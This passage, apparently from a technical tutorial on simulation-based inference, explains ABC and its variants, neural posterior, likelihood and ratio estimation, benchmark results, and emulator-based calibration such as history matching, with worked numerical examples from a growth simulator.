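Beaumont and colleagues' regression adjustment corrects accepted draws for the remaining mismatch. The analyst regresses the parameter on the summaries among the accepted runs, giving more weight to the closer ones, and then shifts each draw:

adjusted θ = θ − (prediction from the simulated summaries) + (prediction from the real summaries)

In the example with one observation, the regression line has slope 1. Suppose the real observation is 0 and ABC has kept a draw of 3.2 whose simulated observation was 2.5. The adjustment moves the draw to 0.7. Adjusting every draw this way brings the standard deviation back to exactly 1 at any tolerance. The correction is exact only because the relationship is a straight line with constant scatter. Beaumont describes a later version that uses a neural network to allow for curves and changing scatter. He also warns that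 if the real summaries lie outside the range the simulator produced, the regression extrapolates and the result can be badly wrong. The adjustment can also push a draw past the limits of the prior, for instance by making B negative.

Even with regression, most draws from a broad prior have no chance of reproducing the data, like those that explode before year 100 in the growth example. Combining ABC with Markov chain Monte Carlo can avoid this. The algorithm proposes a setting near the current one, runs the simulator there, and moves only if the result is within tolerance and the proposal passes a random test based on the prior. Otherwise it counts the current setting again. The chain stays mostly among settings with high posterior probability, but it can get stuck at one that rarely reproduces the data, because nearby settings rarely do either. One remedy is to start with a loose tolerance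 and tighten it during the first part of the run.

Sequential Monte Carlo moves a whole population of draws instead. The first round is rejection ABC with a loose tolerance. In each later round, the algorithm picks survivors at random, perturbs them slightly, simulates again and applies a tighter tolerance. It then weights each new draw by its prior density divided by its proposal density. Without these weights, repeated selection would narrow the posterior artificially. Beaumont reports that the first version, published in 2007, had a bias that several groups corrected in 2009. *Adaptive approximate Bayesian computation* (2008) describes setting each tolerance from the distances in earlier rounds, so the analyst need not fix the sequence in advance. Once the proposals resemble the posterior, a tighter tolerance rejects more runs without improving the answer much, which Beaumont calls a "brick-wall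 effect".

### Doing without a tolerance, or without summaries

Synthetic likelihood, which Simon Wood introduced in 2010, removes the tolerance. At each trial setting the analyst runs the simulator perhaps 200 times, computes the mean and covariance matrix of the summaries, and assumes the summaries follow a multivariate normal distribution. The analyst then uses the density of that distribution at the recorded summaries in place of the likelihood in an ordinary Markov chain. A chain that visits 10,000 settings takes 2 million runs, but using ten summaries instead of two adds little computation, so the method can need far fewer runs than rejection ABC.

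The normal assumption is reasonable for averages over many observations but can fail in a growth model. At s = 0.0075 and B = 1, a noise-free run ends at 4, like the others. With shocks, however, a few runs in a thousand explode before year 100, and one is enough to ruin the simulated mean and covariance. Rejection ABC discards such runs.

Another approach avoids summaries by measuring the distance between the whole distribution of the real data and that of the simulated data. For two equally long lists of numbers, the analyst can compute one such measure, the Wasserstein distance, by sorting both lists and averaging the gaps between corresponding entries. For growth rates of 1, 2 and 4 percent against 2, 3 and 4 percent, the gaps are 1, 1 and 0, and the distance is 0.67. But sorting discards the order of events, so a century in which growth rises steadily from 1 to 2 percent is at distance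 zero from one in which it falls steadily from 2 to 1. To learn about B, the analyst could instead pair each year's output with the growth that followed and compare those pairs, which requires annual data.

For simulators in which each period depends only on the one before, White, Kypraios and Preston (2013), in *Piecewise Approximate Bayesian Computation*, split the posterior into factors that each involve only part of the data. They run ABC separately on each factor and combine the results. Because a single step is much easier to match than a whole history, they need no summaries and can use a strict tolerance. The growth simulator with annual output has this structure, but its exact likelihood is available, so the method isn't needed there. It would be useful if a more complicated program generated each year's growth.

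### Comparing models

ABC offers a simple way to compare models using summaries of the data. The analyst gives each model a prior probability, repeatedly draws a model and then its parameters, and counts the accepted runs from each model. With equal prior probabilities, the ratio of two models' counts estimates the Bayes factor for the summaries, which is the ratio of the probabilities that the two models give to those summaries. This may be very different from the Bayes factor for the full data.

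Robert, Cornuet and colleagues (2011), in *Lack of confidence in ABC model choice*, demonstrate the danger with counts that follow either a Poisson or a geometric distribution. The sum of the counts is sufficient for the parameter of each model, so it looks like an ideal summary. But what distinguishes the models is the spread: at an average of 1, the variance is 1 for the Poisson and 2 for the geometric distribution. As the sample grows, the Bayes factor from the sum converges to

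(m + 1)² · e^(−m) / m

where m is the true average and e is here the base of natural logarithms. At m = 1 this is 1.47 in favour of the Poisson, no matter which model produced the data. The Bayes factor from the full data would settle the question with near certainty.

The growth simulator gives a small example of how changing the summary statistics can reverse which model is favoured. Total growth alone gives odds of 60 to 40 for steady growth (B = 0, s = 0.0139) over accelerating growth (B = 0.5, s = 0.01), as in the earlier Bayesian fit. Using the two half-century rates instead gives odds of about 57 to 43 for accelerating growth. Both comparisons use the same record and models, and a smaller tolerance or more runs would not remove the disagreement.

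Robert and colleagues also measured how often this happens in genetics, using artificial data for which they could approximate the exact answer with a lot of computation. In a simple comparison of two population histories, ABC with 24 summaries almost always favored the same history as this reference answer. With 15 summaries it favored the other history in 12 percent of data sets, and in a more complex comparison it did so in 26 percent. They had deliberately made these data sets uninformative, and when they used far more genetic data, ABC selected the correct history every time. They advise treating ABC model probabilities as exploratory and using simulations to check how often the procedure selects the wrong model.

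One later method does not use the Bayes factor. *Fitness landscapes of human microsatellites*, which applies the method to human DNA, describes how Pudlo and colleagues train a random forest, a large collection of decision trees, to classify simulated data sets by the model that produced them. Steady and accelerating growth are settings of the same simulator, so the analyst can take the simpler option of estimating B and reporting its posterior, without choosing between two models. The answer still depends on the summaries.

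### When ABC is still a good choice

Sunnåker and colleagues consider ABC best suited to estimating parameters or making predictions with one or a few candidate models. The simulator must take little compute to run and have few parameters, since each parameter generally needs at least one summary statistic. It is also hard to define a sensible distance between simulated and observed data when the data are long or complicated, which is one reason Deistler and colleagues recommend neural methods for such data.

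Where these conditions hold, ABC is unusually easy to check. Every accepted draw comes with a simulated history that a reader can plot next to the real one, and the analyst chooses only the prior, the summaries, the distance and the tolerance. If she stores all 290,000 simulated histories, she can change the last three without running the simulator again. She can also use the stored histories for the test on artificial data with known parameters. Treating several hundred of them in turn as the real history takes only minutes and shows how often her 90 percent intervals contain the true values.

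## Training a neural network to return the posterior

Rejection ABC wastes most of its simulations. In the growth example it needs about 290,000 runs to keep 1,000, although each discarded run also carries information about how s and B affect growth. Neural posterior estimation (NPE) learns from all of them, and it needs neither a distance nor a tolerance:

1. Draw many parameter settings θ from the prior.
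2. Run the simulator once at each setting, which gives pairs (θ, x) of parameters and data.
3. Train a neural network q(θ | x), which takes data as input and returns a probability density over parameters. Training adjusts the network until the average of log q(θ | x) over the simulated pairs is as high as possible.
4. Feed the real data into the trained network. Its output is the approximate posterior.

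In the simplest version, the network outputs a normal distribution whose mean and variance depend on x. Step 4 is the first step that uses the real data.

### Why the best network returns the posterior

Among all simulated pairs that share the same data x, the parameters follow the posterior for x. For each x, training therefore looks for the density with the highest average logarithm when θ comes from the posterior. In the earlier example with two possible values of s, one year of data gave s = 0.03 a posterior probability of 0.62. If the network gives it probability r, the average log score is

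0.62 · ln r + 0.38 · ln(1 − r)

This is highest at r = 0.62, where it equals −0.66. An overconfident r of 0.9 scores −0.94, and an r of 0.5 scores −0.69. In general, the loss that training minimises splits into two parts:

−E[log q(θ | x)] = average entropy of the posterior + average KL divergence from q to the posterior

The network cannot change the entropy, which measures how spread out the true posterior is. The KL (Kullback-Leibler) divergence measures the mismatch between two distributions. It is never negative and equals zero only when they agree, so the true posterior minimises the loss. Kühmichel, Olischläger and colleagues (2026) point out in *BayesFlow 2* that the logarithm can be replaced by any strictly proper scoring rule, meaning a score that is best on average only for the true probabilities.

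A case that can be solved by hand confirms the result. Let the prior for θ be normal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let x be θ plus normal noise of variance 1. Suppose that the network can return only normal distributions with mean a·x + b and variance v. Its average loss is

½ ln(2πv) + M / (2v), with M = (1 − a)² + a² + b²

M is the mean squared gap between θ and the network's mean. Its minimum is ½, at a = ½ and b = 0, and the loss is then smallest when v equals M. The best network therefore returns mean x/2 and variance ½. Bayes' rule gives the same posterior. The prior and the observation are equally precise, so the mean lies halfway between 0 and x. A network that did not account for the prior and returned mean x and variance 1 would have a loss of 1.42 instead of 1.07. The network is given no formula for the prior, but the prior still affects what it learns because the training values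 of θ are drawn from it.

The same split of the loss helps an analyst choose between two trained networks. The network with the lower loss on simulations held out of training is closer to the true posterior on average, because the entropy is the same for both. But she can't tell from the loss how close it is, since the entropy is unknown outside textbook cases.

### Distributions that are not normal

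A network that outputs a normal distribution cannot represent a posterior with two peaks. Deistler and colleagues illustrate this with a simulator of ball throws where the angle is unknown. A ball that lands 13 metres away could have been thrown at a low angle or a high one, but not at the angles in between, which send it too far. The best normal distribution has the same mean and variance as the true posterior, so it would centre on one of those wrong angles.

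Normalising flows are the usual remedy. A flow starts from a standard normal variable u and bends it through invertible functions. If θ = g(u) and f is the inverse of g, the change-of-variables formula gives the density of θ:

q(θ) = p(f(θ)) · |f′(θ)|

where p is here the standard normal density. The derivative accounts for stretching. Where g spreads an interval of u over a wider interval of θ, the same probability covers more ground and the density falls. For example, let s = 0.02 · exp(u/2), which can never be negative. At s = 0.02, u is 0, the normal density is 0.399 and the derivative of u with respect to s is 100, so the density of s is 39.9. At s = 0.03, u is 0.81, the normal density is 0.287, the derivative is 66.7, and the density of s is 19.1.

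With several parameters, the determinant of the matrix of derivatives (the Jacobian) replaces f′. Flows chain many such functions and multiply their determinants (Zhang, Li and Tang, 2026, *Adapting Neural Posterior Estimators for Simulation-Based Inference in Agent-Based Models*). Designers often make each Jacobian triangular, because its determinant is then the product of the diagonal entries. In NPE, the functions also depend on x, so every data set gets its own distribution. To draw from the posterior, the analyst draws u and applies g. If the last function in the chain maps every number into the range from 0 to 1, no draw of B can leave its prior range, whereas ABC's regression adjustment could move a draw outside it.

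Flow matching and diffusion models, which many image generators use, gradually turn noise into draws from the posterior. In flow matching, the analyst mixes a simulated parameter draw θ with normal noise ε in the proportions 1 − t and t, for random values of t between 0 and 1. She trains a network by least squares to predict ε − θ from the mixture, t and x. To sample from the posterior, she starts with noise at t = 1 and follows the predicted direction back to t = 0 in small steps. These networks need not be invertible, which allows more flexible designs, but each draw takes many network evaluations.

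*Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* tests both on a biochemical model with 72 parameters and more than 27,000 measurements. Training a network and analysing 1,000 artificial data sets took less than a day. MCMC took about three days on a single data set and still failed to explore the parameter space properly. Deistler and colleagues note that users have often found normalising flows easy to work with for typical problems with only a handful of parameters.

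### Compressing a time series

The input x can be a few summary statistics or the raw record. For a long record, the analyst can add an embedding network, which compresses the record into a short list of numbers for the flow. Training both networks together on the same loss makes the compression keep whatever helps to predict the parameters. Fearnhead and Prangle's regression also constructs summaries, but it estimates only the posterior means, whereas training with the NPE loss produces summaries for approximating the whole posterior.

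Common choices for time series are recurrent networks, which process a series one step at a time, and convolutional networks, which slide the same small filters along it. Transformers also work, but they have more weights to fit and may need too many simulations. In one example, Deistler and colleagues infer the masses of two merging black holes from two simulated gravitational-wave signals of 8,192 points each. A convolutional embedding network and a flow, trained on 75,000 simulations, narrowed both masses to a small region.

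### Learning the likelihood or a ratio instead

Neural likelihood estimation (NLE) instead trains a network to return a density over data for given parameters. The analyst multiplies this learned likelihood by the prior and runs MCMC on the product, without further simulation.

Neural ratio estimation (NRE) trains a classifier. Half of its examples are matched pairs, in which θ produced x, and in the other half x comes from a different, randomly chosen setting. If the best possible classifier gives a pair the probability d of being matched, then

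d / (1 − d) = p(x | θ) / p(x)

In the hand-worked normal example with θ = 1 and x = 1, the likelihood is 0.399 and the overall density of x is 0.220. The ratio is therefore 1.82, and the classifier should return d = 0.645. Multiplying the ratio by the prior density, 0.242, gives 0.44, which is the exact posterior density at θ = 1. In real problems, the analyst again needs MCMC to turn the ratio into posterior draws.

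| | NPE | NLE | NRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the network learns | posterior | likelihood | likelihood divided by the overall density of the data |
| Work left for each data set | one pass through the network, milliseconds | MCMC or a similar method, seconds to minutes | the same as for NLE |
| After a change of prior | retrain | rerun MCMC | rerun MCMC |
| Long raw records | embedding network | needs summaries first | embedding network |

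NLE and NRE have an advantage when the data consist of many independent observations. They can learn from single observations and multiply the results, while NPE needs whole simulated data sets of the right size. The years of a single world history are not independent, but if each year depends only on the one before and the record is annual, NLE could learn the density of one yearly step and multiply the densities across years.

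NPE copes better with runs that fail. Nearly half of the draws from the broad growth prior explode before year 100, and an analyst using NPE can simply delete them. Deleting them does not change which parameters produced the surviving histories, so the posterior for a finite record stays correct. Under NLE, the same deletion makes the network learn

p(x | θ) / P(the run stays finite | θ)

At a setting where half of the runs explode, the learned likelihood is twice what it should be, which biases the fit towards explosive settings. Deistler and colleagues warn of this bias for both NLE and NRE. The analyst can remove it by estimating the probability that a run stays finite at each setting and multiplying the learned likelihood by that probability.

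### One network for many data sets, or several rounds for one

A trained NPE network can return a posterior for any data set of the kind it was trained on. Statisticians call this amortisation, because the initial computing time for simulation and training is spread over all later uses. Testing a procedure on 300 artificial histories takes seconds with a trained network, but five hours if each history needs a minute of MCMC.

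A single network can also be trained to work across different priors. Kühmichel and colleagues describe varying the prior during training and giving the network information about it, such as its width, as an extra input. For the growth simulator, one network could then show how the posterior for B changes as the prior moves from near-certainty that B is 0 to a wide prior that allows for acceleration. Reusing a network after the simulator changes is harder. Zhang and colleagues tried adapting trained networks to altered economic models and found savings in some settings but no consistent gain in accuracy.

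The disadvantage is that training does not focus on the observed data. *Simulation-Based Empirical Bayes* (2026) notes that the training objective averages over the kinds of data the model generates, so it rewards accuracy most where simulations are common. Only about 35 of 10,000 simulations from the growth prior match both half-century rates to within 0.1 percentage points, so the network has to interpolate from less similar ones.

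Sequential methods concentrate the simulations on parameters that are plausible given the real data. After a first round from the prior, the analyst draws new parameters from the estimated posterior for the real data, simulates, retrains and repeats. But the new draws no longer follow the prior, so a network trained on them in the ordinary way returns the wrong posterior. In the normal example, suppose the real observation is 2, so the true posterior has mean 1 and variance ½. If the second round draws its parameters from this posterior and trains as before, the posterior serves as a new prior and the observation is counted twice, which gives mean 1.33 and variance 0.33. After ten rounds, the observation has been counted ten times, and the network returns mean 1.82 and variance 0.09.

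One correction puts the ratio of the two sampling distributions into the loss:

loss = −log [ q(θ | x) · p̃(θ) / p(θ) / Z(x) ]

Here p̃ is the distribution that supplied the draws, p is the prior, and Z(x) is the constant that makes the product integrate to one. Training now makes the bracket match the doubly counted result, so q equals the true posterior. In the example, the bracket has precision (one over the variance) 3. Subtracting the proposal's precision of 2 and adding back the prior's precision of 1 gives q a precision of 2, or a variance of ½, which matches the true posterior.

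Truncation avoids the correction because the analyst still draws from the prior, but rejects any setting outside the region that holds, say, 99.9 percent of the current posterior estimate. The accepted draws keep the prior's relative frequencies, so ordinary training gives very nearly the right posterior. For the growth simulator, such a region covers roughly a fifth of the prior's range for s and B together, so truncation would make each simulation about five times as useful. This gain matters little when a run takes a millisecond but a great deal when it takes an hour.

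Both approaches lose amortisation, because a network trained in rounds is accurate only near the data set that guided those rounds. Each artificial history in a test therefore needs its own rounds of training.

### What the benchmarks found

*Benchmarking Simulation-Based Inference* (Lueckmann, Boelts and colleagues, 2021) was the first broad public comparison. It used ten tasks with computable reference posteriors and gave each algorithm between 1,000 and 100,000 simulations. The main score was the accuracy of a classifier trained to tell draws from the approximate posterior apart from reference draws. A score of 0.5 means that the classifier cannot tell them apart, and 1 means that it always can.

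The neural methods generally beat ABC, which did poorly even on a simple normal model once it had ten parameters. Sequential versions usually did better than single-round ones, but their advantage shrank as the number of simulations grew. No algorithm was best on every task, and on some tasks, including a predator-prey model with only four parameters, none came close to the reference posterior within 100,000 simulations. Lueckmann and colleagues also showed that judging a method by how closely its simulations resemble the data is risky, because a method can score well with a good single estimate and a badly wrong spread.

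The benchmark's ranking is now mainly of historical interest. *Diffusion Models in Simulation-Based Inference* reran the ten tasks with newer networks and about 30 million simulations for each. It recommends either flow matching or a diffusion model for such small problems, since their accuracy was similar, but notes that flow matching is easier to set up. Few real simulators are fast enough to run that many times, so other researchers have worked on reducing the number of simulations needed.

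Vetter, Gloeckler and colleagues (2025), in *Effortless, Simulation-Efficient Bayesian Inference using Tabular Foundation Models*, remove the training step altogether. They use TabPFN, a transformer whose developers had already trained it on a large number of artificial tables. Given a table of examples and a new row with one missing entry, TabPFN returns a probability distribution for that entry without any change to its weights. Each simulation becomes a row, with the data in some columns and a parameter in the last. TabPFN predicts only one number at a time, so the method builds the joint posterior in steps:

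q(s, B | x) = q(s | x) · q(B | s, x)

It draws s first, adds that value to the row, and then draws B.

With only 100 simulations, this method clearly beat ordinary NPE and NLE on most benchmark tasks. With 1,000 or 10,000, it was generally competitive, though not always best. TabPFN works well with up to about 10,000 rows and 500 columns, so when Vetter and colleagues had 100,000 simulations, they kept the 10,000 closest to the observed data. This resembles ABC, but the model still estimates the posterior at exactly the observed data, so in principle the selection does not bias the result.

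The paper's hardest test was a model of three neurons in a crab's nervous system. The model has 31 parameters, and 99 percent of prior draws produce implausible signals. An early NPE study had used 18 million simulations, and the best later sequential method used 150,000. Combining TabPFN with truncated rounds took fewer than 50,000 simulations, and about 99 percent of the resulting posterior draws gave valid signals. This method draws samples more slowly than a flow does, so it suits slow simulators better than problems that need very many posterior draws.

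*Pre-trained Tabular Foundation Models as Versatile Summary Networks for Neural Posterior Estimation* (Pickens, Gohel and Satya, 2026) later compared three methods on 17 tasks with 10,000 simulations each. Using TabPFN directly gave the best average score on 11 of them. But every method did badly on the three time-series tasks, which had records of 50 to 100 values, and even the best one typically scored about 0.86. Two of those tasks were simple processes in which each value depends only on the one before.

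Pickens and colleagues also tried using TabPFN only to compress the data, then training a flow on the result. This often described each parameter well on its own but failed to capture how the parameters depend on one another. That error would be serious for the growth simulator. Without noise, s = 0.0139 with B = 0 and s = 0.0075 with B = 1 both lead to an output of 4 in year 100. A posterior with the right range for each parameter but not the link between them could pair s = 0.0139 with B = 1, in which case output goes to infinity around year 72.

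### Choosing a budget, a prior, a number of rounds and software

No formula gives the number of simulations needed in advance. Deistler and colleagues collected 106 published applications and found no significant correlation between the number of parameters and the number of simulations, though most successful applications used at least a few thousand. A practical approach is to start with 10,000, hold some out of training to monitor the loss, then double the number and check whether the posterior changes. The analyst can try several networks on the same simulations. With fewer than about 100 parameters and 100 data values, training usually takes minutes on an ordinary processor.

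Narrowing the prior can save as many simulation runs as using a better algorithm. In the growth example, values of s above 0.025 have almost no posterior probability, so halving the range to 0 to 0.025 doubles the share of useful runs and leaves the posterior almost unchanged. The analyst should use a rough first fit to check that the excluded values are improbable. It also makes sense to keep the range wide enough for the artificial histories she will test the network on.

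A single round is the better default for a fast simulator, because the analyst can test the resulting network on hundreds of histories. Several rounds are worthwhile when there are only a few real data sets and each run is slow. Lueckmann and colleagues found that ABC can still compete on small problems with a fast simulator, and it is enough for the growth model with two half-century rates. NPE becomes more attractive if the analyst wants to use growth in each of the ten decades.

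Two Python packages cover most of this work. The sbi toolkit, which Deistler and colleagues use for their worked examples, offers NPE, NLE and NRE, and lets users swap networks while keeping the same simulations. Vetter and colleagues took their NPE and NLE baselines from sbi and have published their TabPFN code separately. BayesFlow concentrates on amortised inference. Its first version, described in *BayesFlow* (2023), ran only on TensorFlow. Version 2 is a complete redesign that works with all the popular deep-learning libraries and can also be used from R. It includes tools for comparing models, varying the prior and checking a network on simulated data.

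## Replacing a slow simulator with a fast approximation

The methods described so far need thousands of simulator runs, and often hundreds of thousands. If the growth simulator took an hour per run instead of a millisecond, the 290,000 runs for rejection ABC would take one processor 33 years, and a first batch of 10,000 runs for NPE would take 14 months. *Calibrate, Emulate, Sample* (Cleary, Garbuno-Inigo and colleagues, 2020) notes that MCMC often needs about 100,000 runs, too many for a climate model.

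The usual solution is to replace the simulator with an emulator, a statistical model fitted to the simulator's results at a few dozen or a few hundred settings. A good emulator, unlike an ordinary regression, also provides an estimate of its uncertainty at each setting.

### Choosing where to run the simulator

A regular grid of parameter settings soon becomes too large to run in full. *Agent-Based Model Calibration using Machine Learning Surrogates* (Lamperti, Roventini and Sani, 2017) gives the example of a model with five parameters that takes five seconds to run. Trying every combination of ten values per parameter takes about six days of computing, and twenty values per parameter takes six months. With a sixth parameter, the twenty-value grid takes more than ten years.

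A Latin hypercube spreads a fixed number of runs much better. For 20 runs, the analyst cuts each parameter's range into 20 slices and places the runs so that every slice of every parameter contains exactly one. Many arrangements satisfy this, so she picks one that keeps the closest pair of runs as far apart as possible. A Sobol sequence, which fills the largest gaps first, is convenient if she may want to add runs later. *Bayesian History Matching of Complex Infectious Disease Models Using Emulation* (Andrianakis, Vernon and colleagues, 2015) gives a very rough rule of ten runs per parameter, plus one more per parameter for testing the emulator. By that rule, the growth simulator, with its two parameters, would need 22 runs.

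### Predicting the output at an untried setting

Most emulators are Gaussian processes. A Gaussian process treats the simulator's output as an unknown function whose values at any set of points follow a joint normal distribution. The kernel, k(θ, θ′), is the covariance between the outputs at two settings. A common choice is

k(θ, θ′) = σ² · exp(−Σ (θᵢ − θᵢ′)² / (2ℓᵢ²))

where σ is the typical size of the output's variation and ℓᵢ, the length scale, is how far parameter i must move before the output changes substantially. After n runs with outputs f, the prediction at an untried setting θ is normal with

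mean(θ) = m + k(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ (f − m)

variance(θ) = σ² − k(θ)ᵀ K⁻¹ k(θ)

Here m is the prior mean, K is the n-by-n matrix of covariances between the runs, and k(θ) lists the covariances between θ and each run. The predicted mean is a weighted combination of the known outputs in which nearby runs usually count most. The predicted variance is zero at a setting the analyst has already run and rises towards σ² far from all the runs.

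For example, the growth simulator without noise, in continuous time and with s fixed at 0.01, has a log output in year 100 of −ln(1 − B)/B, which is 1.00 at B = 0 and 1.39 at B = 0.5. Suppose these are the only two runs, and the analyst sets m = 1.2, σ = 0.5 and ℓ = 0.5. The correlation between outputs is then 0.88 for settings 0.25 apart and 0.61 for settings 0.5 apart. At B = 0.25, each run gets a weight of 0.88/(1 + 0.61), or 0.55, and the emulator predicts 1.19 with a standard deviation of 0.09, compared with a true value of 1.15.

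In practice the analyst estimates σ and the length scales from the runs, usually by maximum likelihood, and replaces the constant m with a polynomial in the parameters to capture the broad trend. If the simulator is random, she runs it several times at each setting, emulates the average, and adds the sampling variance of that average to the diagonal of K. The emulator then smooths over the noise instead of passing through every point.

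The kernel assumes that the output varies smoothly and is equally variable in all parts of the parameter space. Other kernels, such as the Matérn family, allow rougher functions but usually still assume equal variability. Once σ and the length scales are fixed, the stated uncertainty depends only on where the runs are and not on their outputs f, so a surprising result at one setting does not widen the error bars around it. It is therefore essential to compare the emulator's predictions with runs held out of the fit.

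### Discarding settings instead of looking for the best one

History matching uses an emulator to rule out settings that could not plausibly have produced the record. The name comes from the oil industry, where engineers adjust a model of a reservoir until it reproduces past production and pressure. For a recorded value z, the implausibility of a setting is

I(θ) = |z − mean(θ)| / √(V_emulator(θ) + V_model + V_observation)

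V_emulator is the variance of the emulator's prediction. V_model is the variance of the error that would remain even at the simulator's best setting, and experts often supply it by judgment. V_observation is the variance of the measurement error.

Suppose the observation is 5.0, the emulator's mean at some setting is 6.4, and the three variances are 0.04, 0.09 and 0.03. The variances sum to 0.16, whose square root is 0.4, so the implausibility is 1.4/0.4 = 3.5. Analysts usually discard settings with an implausibility above 3, so they would discard this one. If the analyst trusted the simulator less and raised the model-error variance from 0.09 to 0.25, the sum would be 0.32, the implausibility would be about 2.5, and the analyst would keep the setting.

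The cut-off of 3 rests on Friedrich Pukelsheim's theorem that any continuous distribution with a single peak has at least 95 percent of its probability within three standard deviations of its mean. With several outputs, the simplest rule is to discard a setting if the implausibility for any output exceeds 3. But if 18 independent outputs have normal errors, even the correct setting fails this test about 5 percent of the time, and one poor emulator can rule out good settings. A more cautious rule applies the cut-off to the second- or third-highest implausibility instead.

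Random simulators need a fourth variance, for the shocks. In the growth simulator at B = 0, the shocks give log output in year 100 a variance of 0.04. With a recorded value of 1.39 and no other source of error, history matching keeps every s between about 0.008 and 0.020, a quarter of the prior range. The retained values are not a posterior sample, because history matching keeps both 0.014 and 0.019 without estimating which is more probable.

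The analyst discards settings in waves. After each wave she runs the simulator at new settings inside the remaining region, fits new emulators there and tests again. The new emulators are more accurate because the runs are closer together and the simulator's output usually varies more smoothly over a small region. She can stop when the emulator's variance is small compared with the other variances, because further runs would then hardly change the implausibility.

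### Galaxies and HIV

In *Galaxy Formation* (2014), Vernon, Goldstein and Bower summarise a study they first published in 2010. Their simulator, Galform, has 17 parameters and takes about 20 hours per run. They compared its output with counts of blue and red galaxies at different brightnesses.

| Wave | Simulator runs | Outputs emulated | Share of parameter space left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 993 | 7 | 14.9% |
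| 2 | 1,414 | 11 | 5.9% |
| 3 | 1,620 | 11 | 1.6% |
| 4 | 2,011 | 11 | 0.26% |
| Final runs | 2,000 | none | 0.039% |

None of the 993 runs in the first wave matched the data acceptably. For the last row, Vernon and colleagues applied a stricter cut-off of 2.5 directly to the simulator's output, and 306 runs passed. These runs matched the data better than any the cosmologists had found before. The team used the second- and third-highest implausibility in the early waves and made 200 extra runs per wave to check the emulators.

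Andrianakis and colleagues applied the method to a simulator of HIV transmission in Uganda, with 22 parameters and 18 outputs. A single run took between ten minutes and three hours. Because the simulator is random, they ran each of the 220 settings in the first wave 100 times. The emulators took about a ten-thousandth of a second per setting, so the team could test 550 million settings in under five minutes on a computing cluster. The same job would have taken around 1,000 years with the simulator. About 4 in 100,000 settings remained after the first wave, and after nine waves the remaining region was about 10⁻¹¹ of the original space. In a final batch from this region, 65 percent of the runs fitted all 18 outputs.

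Two of the 18 outputs behaved too irregularly to emulate in the first wave. The team left them out until the region had shrunk, which is safe because failing on one output is enough to discard a setting. A likelihood would have required all 18 from the start. Later waves do not reconsider discarded settings, so Andrianakis and colleagues advise starting with the largest defensible variances. An analyst can reduce the variances in later waves but can increase them only by starting over.

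The same group later emulated the variance of the simulator's output as well as its mean, because some settings produce much noisier epidemics than others. *History matching of a complex epidemiological model of human immunodeficiency virus transmission* (2016) reports that this needed 43 percent fewer simulator runs and took 70 percent as long.

If every setting is ruled out, the simulator, the data or the stated variances must be wrong, whereas a Bayesian fit would still return a posterior. A Bayesian fit can also go wrong if the model-error variance is too small. *Calibration of Complex Computer Simulators using Likelihood Emulation* (2014) set this variance to zero for one kind of data. The calibrated sample then contained only two distinct settings, and their output still did not match those data.

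### From an emulator to a posterior

Cleary and colleagues combine an emulator with a Bayesian fit in three steps, which they call calibrate, emulate, sample:

1. Use a group of simulator runs, the ensemble, to find the region of parameter space that fits the data.
2. Train a Gaussian process on runs from that region.
3. Run MCMC with the emulator in place of the simulator.

The first step uses an ensemble Kalman method, which weather forecasters developed to update a model's state with new measurements. It needs no derivatives of the simulator, because it estimates from the ensemble how the output responds to the parameters. In a simple version, every member moves by

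change in θ = −[cov(θ, output) / (var(output) + V_observation)] · (its output − z)

For example, suppose we run the growth simulator three times at B = 0, with s = 0.01, 0.02 and 0.03. Ignoring noise, the log outputs in year 100 are 1, 2 and 3, and the record is 1.39. If we replace V_observation with the variance of the shocks, 0.04, the factor in square brackets is 0.0094, and one update moves the three settings to 0.0136, 0.0142 and 0.0148. These are close to the best value, 0.0139, but their standard deviation is only 0.0005, which greatly understates the uncertainty of 0.002 that the shocks leave about s.

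Cleary and colleagues use a version that adds noise to keep the ensemble spread out, and then leave the final answer to MCMC. With one output, the log-likelihood in the third step is

−½ · (z − mean(θ))² / V(θ) − ½ · ln V(θ)

where V(θ) is the sum of the emulator and observation variances. The first term is minus half the squared implausibility, without the allowance for model error. Where the emulator is uncertain, V is large and the likelihood is flatter, so the posterior widens to reflect the shortage of runs.

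They tested this on a simulator of fluid flow through porous rock, with ten parameters. An ensemble of 512 members closely reproduced the posterior from MCMC on the real simulator, which had taken tens of thousands of runs, while an ensemble of 128 differed visibly from it for some parameters. The ensemble moves in several steps and each step needs a full set of new runs, so the total number of runs is several times the ensemble size, which reduces the saving over MCMC.

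*Calibration and Uncertainty Quantification of Convective Parameters in an Idealized GCM* (2020) applies the three steps to a simplified general circulation model, a type of climate simulator. The method needed on the order of 100 runs, where MCMC alone would take 100,000 to a million, and its estimated 99 percent regions contained the true parameter values. The data came from the simulator itself, so the true values were known, but the test did not cover model error. Gjini and Morzfeld (2025), in *The Ensemble Kalman Inversion Race*, compared how much computation several ensemble methods need on idealised climate problems and found the methods effective with noisy, time-averaged data.

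### Surrogates for economic models

Economists more often call such an approximation a surrogate. Lamperti and colleagues argue that Gaussian processes are poorly suited to agent-based models, because these models often have dozens of parameters and a small change in one can switch the simulated economy from one kind of behaviour to another. They use boosted decision trees instead. A tree splits the parameter space at cut-off values and predicts a constant in each piece, so it can represent a sudden jump. Boosting adds trees one at a time and fits each mainly to the parameter settings that the earlier trees predicted badly.

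Their surrogate predicts whether a setting meets a criterion chosen by the user, such as passing a statistical test against real data, or how far it is from doing so. In the two models they studied, fewer than 1 percent of settings met the criterion, so a random design would waste nearly all its runs. They therefore work in rounds:

1. Run the simulator at a small initial set of settings, including at least one that meets the criterion.
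2. Train the trees on all the runs so far.
3. Predict the result for a large pool of untried settings.
4. Run the simulator at a random selection of those that the trees predict will meet the criterion.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the budget runs out.

This is efficient, but standard boosted trees don't provide a variance for their predictions, so the analyst can't compute an implausibility from them. In their asset-pricing example, Lamperti and colleagues kept the random seed fixed across all settings, so their surrogate describes the model's response to only one sequence of shocks. Other settings might look better under another sequence. They recommend checking any promising setting, and its neighbours, with the original model.

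A surrogate can also model the loss, the single number that measures the gap between simulated and recorded data. Mi, Ming and colleagues (2026), in *Economic World Model*, do this for a simulated US economy in which neural networks trained on household surveys decide how much people consume and work. Their method, Sobol–RBF, begins with a Sobol sample of settings and then fits a smooth surface through the losses:

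predicted loss(u) = Σ ω_b · ρ(distance from u to run b) + a linear function of u

Here u is a setting with every parameter rescaled to run from 0 to 1, ρ is a fixed function of distance (a radial basis function, hence RBF), and the weights ω come from the fit. The next run goes to the candidate with the lowest value of

predicted loss − γ · distance to the nearest earlier run

The second term rewards exploration. With γ = 0.2, a candidate with a predicted loss of 1.15 at distance 0.4 scores 1.07 and beats one with a predicted loss of 1.10 at distance 0.1, which scores 1.08.

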